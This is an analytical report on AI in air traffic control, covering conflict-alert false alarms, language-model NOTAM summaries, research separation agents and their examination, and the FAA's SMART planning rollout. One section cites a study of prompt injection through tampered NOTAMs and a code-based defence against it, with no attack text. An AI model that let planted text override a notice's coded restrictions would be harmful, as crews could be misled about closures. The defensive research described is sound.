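Suppose that one in 10,000 aircraft movements involves a real conflict. A system detects 99% of these conflicts and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of safe movements. In a million movements there are 100 conflicts, and the system detects 99 of them. It also gives about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is:

99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

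At an airport with 1,000 movements a day, controllers would get about one false alarm every day and one real alert every ten days. They might reasonably begin to doubt the alerts and take longer to respond, which can be just as dangerous as the opposite problem, automation bias.

Even if the system detected every conflict, only about 9% of its alerts would be real. To make half of them real, the developer would have to cut false alarms tenfold, to about one in 10,000 safe movements. An airport can therefore learn little about the alerts from a claim of "95% accuracy". If 5% of safe movements triggered an alert, only about one alert in 500 would be real.

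A second sensor can help, depending on how the system combines the two. The table assumes that both sensors perform as in the example and that their errors are independent.

| When the system gives an alert | Conflicts detected, out of 100 | False alarms per million movements | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects a conflict | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Either of two sensors detects it | Almost 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
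| Both sensors detect it | 98 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring both sensors to agree looks much better, but it assumes that their errors are independent, which is often untrue. Heavy rain can affect radar and cameras together. If one sensor cannot track a certain kind of vehicle, the rule will suppress every alert about it. At LaGuardia, a system that required radar and cameras to agree might have given no alert even with a clear image of the truck. A compromise is to show a quiet warning on the screen when one sensor detects a conflict, and to sound an alarm when both do or when very little time remains.

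### Showing what the system does not know

Controllers also draw conclusions when there is no alert. With one sensor and the figures above, the chance of a real conflict in that case is about one in a million. If the system cannot track one of the vehicles, the screen looks the same, but the lack of an alert provides no information about that vehicle. The chance of a conflict is then back to one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

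The controller's display should show where its coverage has failed. At LaGuardia, the software could not form reliable tracks for the vehicles near the runway. It could have marked that area as uncertain and displayed a warning that conflict alerts might not work there. Such a warning would need its own testing, because controllers would soon start to ignore one that appeared every night.

The display should also mark old data by showing beside each source when its data was collected. A storm moving at 30 knots travels 5 nautical miles in ten minutes, so a dispatcher looking at a ten-minute-old weather image could send a flight towards a gap that has closed. A label such as "updated 18:40" is not enough, because the software may have redrawn the map at 18:40 using much older weather data. In a tower, even a one-second delay matters. Hong Kong's panoramic video lags by up to one second, during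 which a jet landing at 133 knots moves about 225 feet.

Predictions are more useful as a range than as a single figure. An expected delay of 20 minutes could mean a likely range of 15 to 25 minutes or one of 5 to 70. The airline has to check the ranges against actual delays. If the tool gives a 90% range, about nine in ten delays should fall inside it, on storm days as well as on average. A range that is too narrow is worse than none because it gives users a reason to stop looking for other possibilities.

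### Summaries of notices to aviators

Language models can summarise NOTAMs, the notices that dispatchers and pilots read before a flight. A single briefing can contain about a hundred of them, written in capitals and abbreviations. The pilots' federation IFALPA warns that their volume and poor quality often obscure critical information. In 2017, an Air Canada crew at San Francisco nearly landed on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting, although the briefing had included a notice that the parallel runway was closed.

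A summary could prevent or cause such a mistake, depending on its quality. *Application Research and Exploration of Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Information* (ICAO, 2026), which China presented to an ICAO task force in May 2026, describes China's approach. A dedicated model produces a summary of three to five pages, which crews receive with the complete bulletin. The paper acknowledges that language models invent information and give unstable outputs. It reports "a high level of consistency" in preliminary tests but gives no figures. It says that all AI output is subject to verification and calls for more validation before operational use.

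If crews receive the full bulletin along with the summary, they can look up anything in the summary that seems doubtful. They are less likely to notice an omission, because they spend less time on the bulletin when they have a summary, and nothing in the summary prompts them to look for a missing notice. To catch omissions, the people who verify the summary have to start from the bulletin and check that the summary includes each important notice, since starting from the summary would reveal only false statements.

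The flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced a commercial feature that instead shows a plain-language version of each notice as the main text. According to AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* (2026), the pilot can expand this text to see the original, and automated checks evaluate the plain-language version before it appears. Translating each notice separately is less likely to lose a whole notice than writing a five-page summary, but the translation can still leave out a condition, such as that a closure applies only at night. The company promises that pilots will understand notices "faster and with greater confidence", as quoted in AVBrief's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds AI-Decoded NOTAMs Feature*, but greater confidence helps only if the translation is right.

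### How often do language models get notices wrong?

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (Brooker, 2026) provides some of the few published error rates. Brooker mainly studied tampered notices but also tested the models on untampered ones. In artificial scenarios without tampering, two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) understated a real restriction in 4.2% of their answers, each of which assessed one airport. If the errors were independent, a flight with a departure airport, a destination and an alternate would have a 12% chance of at least one understated restriction. The scenarios left out the coded fields of a real notice, so the rate in operation could differ.

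Models can also report problems that don't exist. In a second test, Brooker gave seven models real FAA notices and told them to flag any text that contradicted a notice's coded fields. Four models flagged at most 3% of 60 untampered cases, but two commercial models flagged 18% and 57%. The worst of these would give a dispatcher preparing twenty flights false flags on about eleven of them, even if it checked only the destinations. As with runway alerts, the dispatcher would soon learn to ignore the flags.

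These tests measured understated restrictions and false flags, but not how often a summary of several pages leaves out a notice altogether, which an airline using China's approach would need to know. Researchers in other fields were also slow to measure omissions. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) found no earlier studies of how to measure them, although several had examined invented facts.

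### Making a summary safer

The coded fields offer a strong safeguard. Each notice in the international format has a five-letter code for its subject and condition, such as QMRLC for a closed runway, with free text later in the notice. A conventional program can read the code and set a minimum severity. If the code means "runway closed" and the model rates the notice as minor, the program raises the rating. Brooker tested both such a minimum and an instruction to the model that free text must not override the code. The program can enforce the minimum every time, but the instruction works only if the model follows it.

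This protects the severity rating but not the wording, so a model could label a notice "red" and still describe the closure incorrectly. The most important notices (runway closures, failed landing aids and closed airspace) should therefore appear word for word rather than in a model's summary. A conventional program can pick them out by their codes, and a model could add an explanation underneath. The airline would still need a check for notices with a wrong or vague code, because the program would miss those.

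Each statement in an AI-generated summary of notices should link to the notice it came from, so that a dispatcher who reads "taxiway B closed until 06:00" can check it in seconds. These links make invented statements easier to find, but they don't reveal omissions. To catch those, a program can compare the notice numbers in the bulletin with those in the summary and list every notice the model left out. The list would be long, so it should put the notices most relevant to the flight first.

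An airline also has to measure omissions separately from errors. A summary that accurately describes 19 of 20 relevant notices contains no errors, but its omission rate is 5%. The airline should report what the missing notice was about along with the rate, since a closed runway matters far more than faded paint on a parking stand.

Larger collections of test cases now exist, such as *Knots* (2025), which contains 12,347 expert-annotated notices from 194 regions. If a model processed all of them without losing a critical condition, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below about one in 4,100, but many notices repeat the same wording, so the real assurance would be weaker. A newer model may also have been trained on public test cases, which is a reason to add recent notices from the airline's own routes. Individual notices do not test whether a model can choose the right ones from a bulletin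 of a hundred. The airline therefore also needs complete briefing packs, with experts marking what each summary must include before they see the model's version.

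## How far should AI assist in separating aircraft?

A controller who can see that two aircraft are about to come too close still has to decide what to do. Separation tools can also take over that decision, by recommending an instruction or sending one to the aircraft.

### How software finds and resolves a conflict

The software predicts each aircraft's path from its position, speed, flight plan and the forecast wind, then compares the paths in pairs. En route, two aircraft are in conflict if they will be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time.

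For two aircraft flying straight, let r be the position of one relative to the other and v their relative velocity. They are closest after a time t*, at a distance d:

t* = −(r · v) / |v|², and d = |r + v t*|

Suppose two jets at the same level, each flying at 480 knots, approach the same point at right angles. One is 40 nautical miles from it and the other 48. The formula puts them closest after five and a half minutes, 5.7 nautical miles apart, so there is no conflict. If the farther jet flies 5% faster than predicted, the gap shrinks to 4.1 nautical miles, which is a conflict.

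Height is harder to predict. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The industry's standard performance model had an average error of 1,009 feet per minute in the rate of descent. The paper's own model, trained on local flights, reduced this to 566, but after two minutes an error of that size would still put the predicted height off by more than the minimum vertical separation. A tool therefore has to allow for a range of possible paths for each aircraft.

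To resolve a conflict, the tool changes the heading, level or speed of one or both aircraft. With headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 flight levels, one aircraft has 1,440 combinations of heading and level, and a pair has about two million. Speed changes work slowly, since slowing a 480-knot jet by 5% sets it back only 2 nautical miles in five minutes. After each change, the tool must predict all the paths again, because a turn that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another.

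### Agent Mallard

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Agent Mallard. It is part of Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

Mallard reduces the number of choices by keeping aircraft on predefined routes. Each route has a centreline with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. If two jets meet head-on and each moves to the lane on its left, they pass 7 nautical miles apart. Satellite navigation should keep each within 1 nautical mile of its lane, which leaves the required 5 between them. Kent and colleagues treat this accuracy as guaranteed, but the navigation standard they rely on requires it for only 95% of the flight time, so someone would still have to watch for an aircraft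 that strays.

Mallard's main principle is to simulate every plan before issuing any of it. Every few seconds, it takes the most efficient plan for each aircraft in its sector (the block of airspace it controls) and for those due to enter within 15 minutes. It simulates the next hour under expected conditions, then with different winds and slower pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which the radio fails and every aircraft continues on its last instruction.

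If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, Mallard deals with the earliest conflict first. It assigns the conflict to one of 36 classes, according to whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle at which they meet and which is faster. Each class has a ranked list of standard manoeuvres that the designers drew up with controllers. Mallard inserts the first manoeuvre into the plans, changing only the part that caused the conflict, and simulates the whole sector again. If this creates a new conflict, it tries to resolve that too, up to three manoeuvres deep. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next manoeuvre on the list. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart, even if a more efficient one exists.

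The instructions depend on conditions rather than clock times. For example, an aircraft might rejoin its route once it has passed the other aircraft, so a headwind delays the turn without making it unsafe. A controller can also trace each instruction to a particular conflict and a familiar manoeuvre.

If no plan works, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. This fallback needs a separate check, because an aircraft can pass through an occupied level on its way to an empty one.

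Mallard may be too slow. With six manoeuvres for each conflict, the worst case takes 259 simulations of the sector for every set of conditions. According to Pepper and colleagues, Bluebird's simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one simulated hour takes 72 seconds. To finish in time, Mallard would need a much faster model or many simulations running in parallel. Mallard also relies on the same simulator that Bluebird plans to test it in. If the simulator models descents incorrectly, Mallard's plans will be based on the same error, and the test will not reveal it.

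Mallard isn't intended for severe weather that forces aircraft off their routes, so controllers would take over on the hardest days, perhaps with little recent practice. So far, Kent and colleagues have built the main components and tried them on a few simple scenarios. Controllers who went through examples with them found the reasoning familiar.

### Reinforcement learning in unfamiliar traffic

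A reinforcement-learning agent has no list of manoeuvres, and nobody can tell from its weights why it gives a particular instruction. The behaviour it learned in a simulator may also work only for the traffic it trained on.

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained agents to separate simulated air taxis by changing their speed. In the training airspace, which had two crossing routes, loss of separation totaled over all pairs of aircraft averaged 899 seconds per run with their deepest neural network and 1,016 with the shallowest. In a new layout where three routes merged, the deepest averaged 713 seconds and the shallowest only 30. A developer who compared only the results from the training airspace would have chosen the network that performed far worse in the new one.

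On randomly drawn routes, even the shallow network averaged 1,569 seconds (26 minutes), although near-collisions remained very rare. The aircraft in that test also had different preferred speeds, and the agent could not turn them or change their altitude, so unfamiliar routes may not be the main reason for this average.

Bad data can also make ordinary traffic unfamiliar to an AI system. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) shifted the positions reported to an agent trained to separate delivery drones by up to 60 metres in the most misleading direction. Near-collisions, which they define as two drones within 100 metres of each other, rose from 0.02 to 0.67 per run.

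They then tried two safeguards that assumed aircraft were in the most dangerous positions consistent with the data. The first replaced any action that failed a safety check looking one second ahead, and made almost no difference. The second gave the agent these worst-case positions and let it choose its own action, which reduced near-collisions by about 90% on average. When the data were accurate, however, the second safeguard increased near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08.

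A rule-based checker can therefore fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Mallard's hour of simulation suits the problem better, if the simulator is accurate. Zongo and Wei note that replacing unsafe actions lets engineers prove a property of the checker that holds whatever the agent does. A regulator may value that proof even though the method did worse in their experiment.

Learned agents also tend to send many small corrections, which would congest a radio frequency. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that merges each burst of corrections into one normal instruction. This makes the output easier to use, but it doesn't make an unsafe turn safe.

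### An examination for machines

Bluebird has also tested two of its agents on a version of the exam that human trainees take. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, based the exam on NATS's five-month basic course, which follows the British regulator's requirements. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped decide which parts of the course to test AI agents on.

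The examination takes place in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the airspace and its traffic. Bluebird's twin covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It can reproduce real variation in climb rates, speeds and pilots' response times. For the examination, however, it imitates the training college's simulator and an invented sector called Medway. To check the imitation, the researchers replayed trainees' instructions in the twin. In the three examination exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their positions in the college's simulator.

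The agents could practise on about 30 exercises. The examination used three other 30-minute exercises that their developers had not seen. An instructor watched each run, graded it on a four-point scale and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and gave a final grade in each of four areas. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors would grade machines consistently. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was about as good for agents as for trainees.

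Hawk follows rules based on interviews with controllers. Falcon is an optimiser that adjusts the paths of all the aircraft together. Both took the examination in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August.

| Area | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (effective instructions) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
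| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (agreed handover to the next sector) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level, and one of these errors involved two other sectors. Its developers then changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level. Bluebird seems to have used the same three exercises both times, so some of the improvement may come from the detailed comments on the first attempt.

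The safety grades are the most informative. In the comments that Carvell and colleagues quote, neither agent had lost separation, so both would have scored perfectly in a study that counted only losses. The assessors failed them because trainees must *ensure* separation, meaning that the aircraft would stay apart even if they received no further instructions. The comments on Hawk list six failures to do this and one unsafe instruction.

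### What a pass would leave out

A pass would show that an agent can apply basic controlling technique in three orderly exercises, but it would be weak evidence about rare failures. At 95% confidence, three independent runs without a loss of separation are compatible with a loss in as many as 63% of runs.

Human trainees take an equally short examination, but those who pass go on to advanced training and then handle real traffic under supervision. Examiners also have long experience of how a person's skills carry over to new situations, but no such experience with Hawk.

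The examination leaves out radio communication, which causes many of a controller's difficulties. One of the failures at LaGuardia, for example, was that a truck's crew heard an order to stop but did not realise it was for them. In the examination, the agents send their instructions as text, several at a time if necessary, and do not have to notice when a pilot repeats one incorrectly. They also do not negotiate with neighbouring sectors or manage aircraft without a working transponder, and the researchers can switch off the wind if an agent cannot cope with it.

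Controllers have since watched both agents at work, with on-screen markings showing which other aircraft influenced each decision. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controllers often judged the agents to fall short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk reacted to a jet that was catching up with another at 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". At that rate, a gap of 10 nautical miles takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5. Falcon displayed complete plans for all the aircraft, which the controllers found useful but hard to take in. The markings helped them diagnose the agents' mistakes, and repeated mistakes rightly made them trust the agents less.

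### Trials with real traffic

Carvell and colleagues know of no system in service that makes separation decisions for controllers. They consider the closest to be ARGOS, a prototype from the European organisation Eurocontrol that uses hand-written methods. The FAA's SMART tool plans traffic flows but does not separate aircraft.

Bluebird originally aimed to have an AI system control airspace in live trials, according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. Its later plan is more cautious. Karp and Iannotta, in *Aerospace America*, describe a shadow trial planned for 2026, in which the agent would receive live data through a one-way link and send instructions only to virtual aircraft in the twin. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) also gives a shadow trial as an aim. By early December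 2026, Bluebird did not appear to have published any results from such a trial.

Karp and Iannotta report an earlier trial on recorded traffic, in which an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", which is hard to assess without error rates. NATS has also used the twin in recruitment, to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

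A live shadow trial would test whether an agent can cope with real traffic and imperfect data. As with the rerouting tool, it would be a less conclusive test of the advice, because no real aircraft would receive the agent's instructions and only the twin could predict their effects.

### Überlingen and the order of authority

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Each crew had followed an instruction that could have kept the aircraft apart, but the instructions came from different sources.

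Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was working at two desks while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS orders and repeated his instruction.

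Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. With less than a minute left, nobody could work out which plan should apply, so the rules needed to settle it in advance, but they did not. In their 2004 report, German accident investigators found that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions more weight than TCAS, whereas many other pilots had learned to follow TCAS.

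A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided and the evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people. In November 2003, after Überlingen, ICAO clarified in its procedures that crews must follow a TCAS order over a controller's instruction. A controller who learns of such an order must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

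TCAS has priority over the controller because of two advantages, not because it is automatic. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends, and they update their information faster than the controller's radar. A separation agent on the ground has neither advantage, so if one enters service, TCAS should come first, then the controller, then the agent.

The agent must also stop instructing any aircraft that is following TCAS, and plan other traffic around it. Controllers usually learn of a TCAS order from the pilot over the radio. An agent that receives only radar data and text would need another reliable way to find out, or it could repeat the Zurich controller's mistake.

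### The case for more automation, and the case against

The practical case for automation rests on traffic and staffing. Karp and Iannotta report that NATS expects jet traffic to grow by 2% a year, which would add 22% in ten years. Controllers take three years to train, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*, so providers cannot fill a shortage quickly.

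AI that only gives advice may do little to reduce the number of controllers needed. If a controller has to check every instruction properly, the sector still needs that controller, and checking may take as long as making the decision. An agent saves staff mainly if it lets one person handle more aircraft or acts without waiting for approval, and both make it harder to recover when the agent fails.

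Suppose a controller can handle 15 aircraft alone and 20 with an agent. If the agent stops working in a busy hour, the controller has five aircraft too many and has not been choosing their paths. The provider could limit the sector to 15 aircraft, but then the agent would add no capacity.

Supporters of automation can point to Mallard's radio-failure simulation as a possible solution to the problem of recovery. If every plan stays safe for 15 minutes without further instructions, staff have that long to split the sector and hold back new arrivals. This is the strongest reply to the problem, but it depends on accurate predictions and on agents that reliably ensure separation. Hawk and Falcon failed their examination because they did not reliably keep aircraft separated.

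Airspace's *Assessing the potential of artificial intelligence*, an article from the air traffic control industry, predicts that the controller will always have the final decision, but that AI will do most of the work and pass on only what is out of the ordinary. A controller could then be accountable for hundreds of routine instructions that he or she had barely looked at.

One answer is to hold the organisation responsible for its system. There is some precedent, since a Swiss court convicted four managers of the Zurich control service in 2007 over the Überlingen collision. This approach is fairer to the controller, but somebody on duty still needs the time and information to stop a bad instruction.

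Both sides can cite the Überlingen collision. Software monitoring the traffic continuously could have detected the conflict minutes before the controller did. But Zurich already had a conflict alert, and maintenance had disabled its visual warning that night. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert worked, tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through because of the same maintenance.

The evidence supports trials of agents that advise on conflicts at least five minutes away, when a controller still has time to reject the advice and find another solution. It does not yet support agents that send instructions to real aircraft, because the agent with the best published result failed the safety part of a beginner's examination.

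### Safeguards for advising and for acting

An agent that sends instructions needs everything that an advisory agent needs, and more, because an error reaches the pilot without a controller's approval.

| Safeguard | Agent that advises | Agent that sends instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The controller decides, and TCAS overrides both | The controller can also take over any aircraft with one action, after which the agent stops instructing it |
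| Time | Advice arrives early enough to refuse it and replan | Every plan also stays safe for 15 minutes without further instructions |
| Operating domain | Stated sectors, traffic levels and weather | Also a handover to staff before conditions leave that range |
| Independent check | A separate conflict alert that does not use the agent's predictions | The check can also block an instruction |
| Traffic limit | As many aircraft as the controller can properly check | As many as the staff on duty could take over |
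| Evidence | Examinations that include radio errors and bad data, then a live shadow trial | Also a long record of advisory use, with the reason for each refusal |

The traffic limit will probably cause the most argument, because it gives up some of the capacity that justified buying the agent. A provider could raise the limit gradually, based on simulator tests that switch the agent off without warning and measure how many aircraft the staff can safely take over.

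If a provider first lets an agent act in a quiet sector at night, controllers will have few aircraft to take over. But the Überlingen collision happened in light night traffic, with one controller working at two desks and maintenance under way. A provider that starts at night should therefore keep as many controllers on duty as it would without the agent, and should not schedule maintenance on the alerts or telephones while the agent is in control.

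## What does the US rollout of AI traffic planning show?

Since 10 November 2026, the FAA has used an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in the airspace of all 22 of its en route centres, which handle flights between airports. SMART predicts where there will be more flights than the airspace or an airport can take, and recommends changes to schedules and routes. It does not keep aircraft apart, so people have more time to reject a bad recommendation than a controller has to reject a bad separation instruction. But the FAA went from a first trial to nationwide use in seven weeks, and has published little about how well the tool works or how well its staff check it.

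### One contract for two systems

On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence, whose software some major airlines already use, to supply two systems. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the first, Flow Management Data and Services, as the new technological backbone of the Command Center. This system combines flight plans, airline schedules and live positions to estimate traffic and capacity. The second, SMART, is an add-on that coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

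FedScoop reports that the 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million. That sum covers both systems, so reports that call SMART an $875 million system overstate its price. Development began before the award. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in May that three competing companies had each built a digital twin of US airspace and used machine learning to manage flight paths in it, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026).

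The case for such a tool is strong. The FAA says that staff often need numerous screens and spreadsheets to see weather, traffic and airport capacity, and SMART puts this information in one place. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April that the software would also flag conflicts up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes, according to Quartz (2026). If airlines have scheduled ten arrivals in 15 minutes at an airport that can land eight, moving two of them in advance is much cheaper than having them circle on the day.

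*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant in the project as saying that it was not focused on "safety critical functions". That is fair for most errors, which would cause delays of a few minutes. The main danger is an overloaded sector. This is more than a remote possibility because the tool is meant to help the FAA use large amounts of airspace that it now leaves empty, and some of that space protects controllers when forecasts are wrong.

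Suppose a sector's controllers can handle 15 aircraft and planners normally send 11. If three more arrive than predicted, the controllers have 14 and can cope. If a better tool lets planners send 14, the same error gives the controllers 17, two more than they can handle. More accurate forecasts can justify a smaller margin, but only if the errors shrink along with it.

### Who can refuse a recommendation?

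*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how a recommendation gets from the data to a local facility. The table adds the people who deal with the flight afterwards.

| Step | What happens | Can anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 200 streams on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing enter one platform | No formal refusal, so a wrong input continues unless someone notices it |
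| Software | SMART predicts congestion and recommends a change | No person is involved |
| FAA specialists in Washington | They analyse the output and forward recommendations | Yes |
| Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia | It sends the recommendations to individual facilities | Probably, since it approves measures that affect several facilities |
| Local management | Managers decide whether to use the recommendation | Yes |
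| Controllers | They keep the aircraft separated | They can change a flight's path for safety, but their power to override an accepted recommendation is unclear |
| Dispatcher and captain | They check the route and fuel before release | They can decline to release the flight if they think it unsafe |

News reports differ on who decides whether to follow the AI's recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes The New York Times as saying that controllers can heed or ignore them. *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) reports the FAA as saying that local leadership makes that choice. The difference matters on a busy shift because a controller may be free to ignore a computer's suggestion but not a traffic plan that a manager has already adopted.

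The value of having three reviews before a recommendation takes effect depends on whether the reviewers check independently. If each reviewer independently caught half of the bad recommendations, only one in eight would get through. If the second and third reviewers assumed that the specialists in Washington had already checked, half would get through. All three may also be using the same wrong forecast.

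The specialists also have more to review now. Around Washington, SMART contributed to fewer than four reroutes a day. If each of the 22 centres produced them at that rate, the specialists would handle about 80 a day, plus every rejected recommendation. Even if they had plenty of time for each check in October, they may have much less during next summer's storms.

### What the 180 reroutes prove

When the FAA announced the nationwide extension, it said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch. The agency reported that these flights were on average 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That adds up to 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. The figures are believable, but they don't establish that SMART caused the savings or that traffic as a whole moved faster.

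Each flight flew only one route, so calculating the saving required an estimate of how long the original route would have taken. If that estimate came from SMART's own forecasts, the reported saving is probably too large. Even when two routes take equally long, random forecast errors can make the new one look much faster. SMART would then recommend the new route and report a saving on a flight that gained nothing. Comparing actual flight times with those of similar flights that kept their original routes would avoid this.

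FAA specialists and airline dispatchers also rerouted flights before SMART existed, so they would have moved some of the 180 anyway.

The FAA's total excludes the recommendations that people rejected. If SMART made 2,000 recommendations, people rejected more than nine in ten, and the average saving covers only the ones they accepted.

A reroute can also delay other flights by filling a sector or an arrival slot that another aircraft would have used. The 180 flights saved 1,800 minutes in total. If each reroute delayed five other flights by two minutes, those delays also added up to 1,800 minutes and there was no net saving.

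None of the published figures measures safety. Useful safety figures for a planning tool would include how many sectors exceeded their limit, how often controllers had to undo a reroute, and how many rerouted flights arrived with less fuel than planned. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a serious problem, the upper bound on the rate of such problems would still be about 1 in 60 by the 3/n rule.

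The FAA could have answered most of these questions with a simple trial. Specialists would have used SMART's advice on randomly chosen days and planned as before on the others, while the tool ran in shadow mode. After 90 days, the FAA could have compared the delay of all flights in the region and the number of overloaded sectors between the two groups of about 45 days each.

### Nationwide after 50 days

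SMART began operating on 21 September in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, in what the FAA called a limited mode. Belmore reports that the FAA planned to extend it gradually over the next several months. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use. Such an evaluation would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA extended the tool to all 22 centres on 10 November, after 50 days.

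The FAA may have had good reasons for the extension. Its internal results may have been clear, or it may regard the wider use as part of the evaluation. If the tool works, delay would also deprive passengers and airlines of its benefits. But the FAA did not explain in its announcement what SMART had to achieve before the extension or, as Ryan notes, answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

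The extension also made the tool harder to evaluate. Until 10 November, the centres without SMART provided a comparison. A fall in delays around Washington but not elsewhere would have been some evidence that the tool worked. Adding a few centres at a time, in random order, would have kept a comparison group for months.

The fifty-day autumn trial also covered only part of the operating domain. It missed the summer thunderstorms that cause days like the one at Newark, and it ended before winter. Good results over Washington in October are weak evidence of how the system would perform in Florida in July or Chicago in a snowstorm. The altitude range may have been narrow too. Before the launch, Daleo wrote in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the first demonstration would concentrate on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

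### The questions from Congress

In a letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART and provide documents about it. They asked whether the FAA had made a formal in-service decision, its approval for a new system to enter operational use, and whether its own air traffic organisation or the Department of Transportation chose the launch date. They also asked whether anyone had signed a safety risk document, which records a system's hazards and how the agency will control them, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

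The lawmakers also asked what training staff had received, how much weight staff should give the recommendations, and whether staff could override one after local management had accepted it. They asked whether the FAA records each acceptance and override. Several sources had told them that front-line staff received only a few days' notice of the launch, or none, and they warned of automation bias among overworked staff.

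Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, had already called for a suspension on launch day. He said controllers had not been consulted on the design or trained, and that AI must not substitute for rebuilding the workforce. The FAA says it has about 11,000 controllers in its towers, the most in a decade. On 2 October, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer helped lead the letter asking for a pause.

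The controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing or testing SMART, according to America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a news tracker that cites Ars Technica. Its complaint is about a practical gap, though a union also has an interest in protecting jobs. Controllers know which routes look empty on a screen but are awkward to work, and they deal with the traffic that a poor plan produces.

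Airlines have been more positive about SMART in public than in private. The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised it in the FAA's launch announcement. But according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), Politico had reported days earlier that airlines could not get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out. Both accounts can be true, because airlines would gain a great deal from better planning but also have to plan their schedules, crews and fuel around the FAA's decisions. They may also be reluctant to criticise their regulator openly.

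On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their concern that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually describes errors by language models, but the FAA and Duffy describe SMART as software that predicts traffic from data, so a more likely failure is a confident forecast that turns out wrong. Outsiders cannot confirm this until the FAA says which models SMART contains, which the Democrats also asked in their October letter.

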